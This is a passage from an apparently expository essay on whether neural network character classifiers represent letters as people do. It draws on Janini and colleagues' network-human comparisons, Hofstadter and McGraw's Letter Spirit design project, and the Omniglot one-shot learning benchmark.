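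The object network agreed with people better than the letter network did. Its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the search times, where the highest any model could achieve with such data was roughly 0.89. The letter network's early layers agreed moderately with people, and its last three hardly agreed at all. On the search task, even its best layer did not agree with people significantly better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the letters did. Training the object network further on letters never improved its agreement with people and sometimes reduced it.

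Janini and colleagues conclude that people probably recognise letters using general visual features and learn only how to identify letters from them. They cite a study of two Indian scripts in which readers and non-readers of a script perceived nearly the same similarities between its letters.

The letter network could have a code for letter identity and still match people's similarity judgements poorly, because those judgements concern shape, and a code for identity should leave out much of it. In a fully collapsed network, all letters are equally far apart, so the distances couldn't match anyone's judgements. The letter network had not fully collapsed, since its last hidden layers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with an arrangement based purely on identity.

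The object network wasn't trained to distinguish letters, yet a simple classifier applied to its middle and later layers could tell pairs of letters apart with an average accuracy of 95 to 97 per cent across fonts and sizes. Decoding the letter a from a network's hidden activity, a common kind of evidence, therefore doesn't show that the network represents that letter, because its features may just be rich enough to distinguish many shapes, including a's. The study used only lower-case letters, so it doesn't test whether those features would group A with a.

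### Making a letter in a new style

Douglas Hofstadter thought that having a concept of a letter required far more than recognizing it reliably. *Letter Spirit* (Hofstadter and McGraw, 1993) describes a project to build a program that would take a few letters in an unfamiliar style and design the rest of the alphabet to match. The program would have to understand what makes an *a* an *a* in any style, and what the *a*, *b* and *c* of one style have in common.

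They restricted letters to straight segments on a grid of 3 by 7 points to keep the problem manageable. A designer can switch each of 56 segments on or off, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible patterns. By 1993 people had designed about 600 complete alphabets on this grid. One of the paper's illustrations turns an e into a z and then into an a by changing one segment at a time, so patterns that overlap heavily can still be different letters.

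Hofstadter and McGraw think of a letter as a set of roles, not as a shape. For example, the a in most printed books has a small loop and, over it, a curve like an umbrella handle. A designer can stretch each role only so far before the letter stops working. One shape can also fit several sets of roles. Most educated Americans think of x as two crossing slashes, while English schoolchildren learn to write it as two crescents touching back to back.

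The program is also meant to use roles to carry style from one letter to another. If the crossbar of a t is unusually high, the program should detect this and make a similar change in other letters. Many letters have no crossbar, so it would have to find a part with a comparable role and raise that part without making the letter unrecognisable. The design called for separate components to recognise letters, judge style, explore ideas for letters and draw them. *Letter Spirit (part two)* (Rehling, 2001) describes later work on the program, again with separate components for recognising, judging and drawing letters.

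Character classifiers fall far short of this demand. Some have features that resemble parts of letters, such as the top stroke of a 5 in Pearce and colleagues' bilinear network. But nothing in their training shows how far a part can stretch, or which part of an "a" corresponds to the crossbar of a "t".

### Learning a character from one example

Omniglot, a dataset that Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 2015, tests a more modest version of the same idea. It contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people, with the pen strokes recorded. In the best-known test, a person or program sees one example of an unfamiliar character and has to find another example among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People made errors 4.5 per cent of the time, and a convolutional network 13.5 per cent.

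The researchers also built a model that treats a character as a set of instructions for drawing it. From one image, the model infers which strokes probably produced the character and can vary them to make new examples. Its error rate was 3.3 per cent. When judges compared its drawings with people's drawings of the same character, they identified the machine's work 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model had an advantage over the network because it had learned about drawing from recorded strokes in other alphabets.

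In a 2019 progress report, the same researchers found that neural networks had become much better at recognising a character from one example. One network given extra training characters had an error rate of 1.5 per cent. But most of this work covered only recognition, while Omniglot also includes breaking characters into strokes, drawing new examples, and inventing characters that fit an alphabet. The researchers concluded that the newer networks were still far from learning characters as people do, because people can do all these tasks with the same knowledge. Janini and colleagues suggest that a model based on the movements used to draw letters might explain the part of human letter perception that their object network did not.

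### Are recognition and design the same ability?

Hofstadter and McGraw believe that creativity follows automatically from sufficiently flexible concepts. If they are right, a system that can't design an "a" lacks a sufficiently flexible concept of the letter. But this belief motivated their project, and they don't present it as a finding.

One reply is that recognising letters and designing them are different abilities. Most people who read fluently couldn't design a good typeface, and Hofstadter and McGraw themselves say that doing so takes years of practice. A brain injury can even separate reading from ordinary handwriting. Since the late nineteenth century, neurologists have described patients who can still write but can't read what they have written.

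A program may be able to design letters or recognise them without being able to do both. Hofstadter and McGraw discuss DAFFODIL, a program that makes new typefaces by replacing each stroke of a letter with an ornament. It can't tell whether the result looks like an A. A character classifier can recognise an A but can't design one. If making new letters were enough for having the concept of a letter, we would have more reason to credit DAFFODIL with that concept than to credit a classifier that reads thousands of people's handwriting.

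Hofstadter and McGraw would not accept DAFFODIL as a designer, because people supply its strokes and ornaments and it can't judge its own work. In Letter Spirit, recognition and drawing are separate components, but both depend on the same concepts of letters. On this view, a typical reader has some of what the project requires, since someone who can't draw a typeface can often still tell that an a doesn't belong with the b and c beside it.

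This suggests a test that doesn't require a classifier to draw anything. Researchers could show it the grid alphabets that people have designed and check whether it recognises the more unusual a's. They could also check whether its hidden activity contains information about style that is the same for a, b and c. If it failed to recognise a's that people read easily, that would be evidence that it doesn't represent the letter, even for someone who thinks recognition is all that matters.
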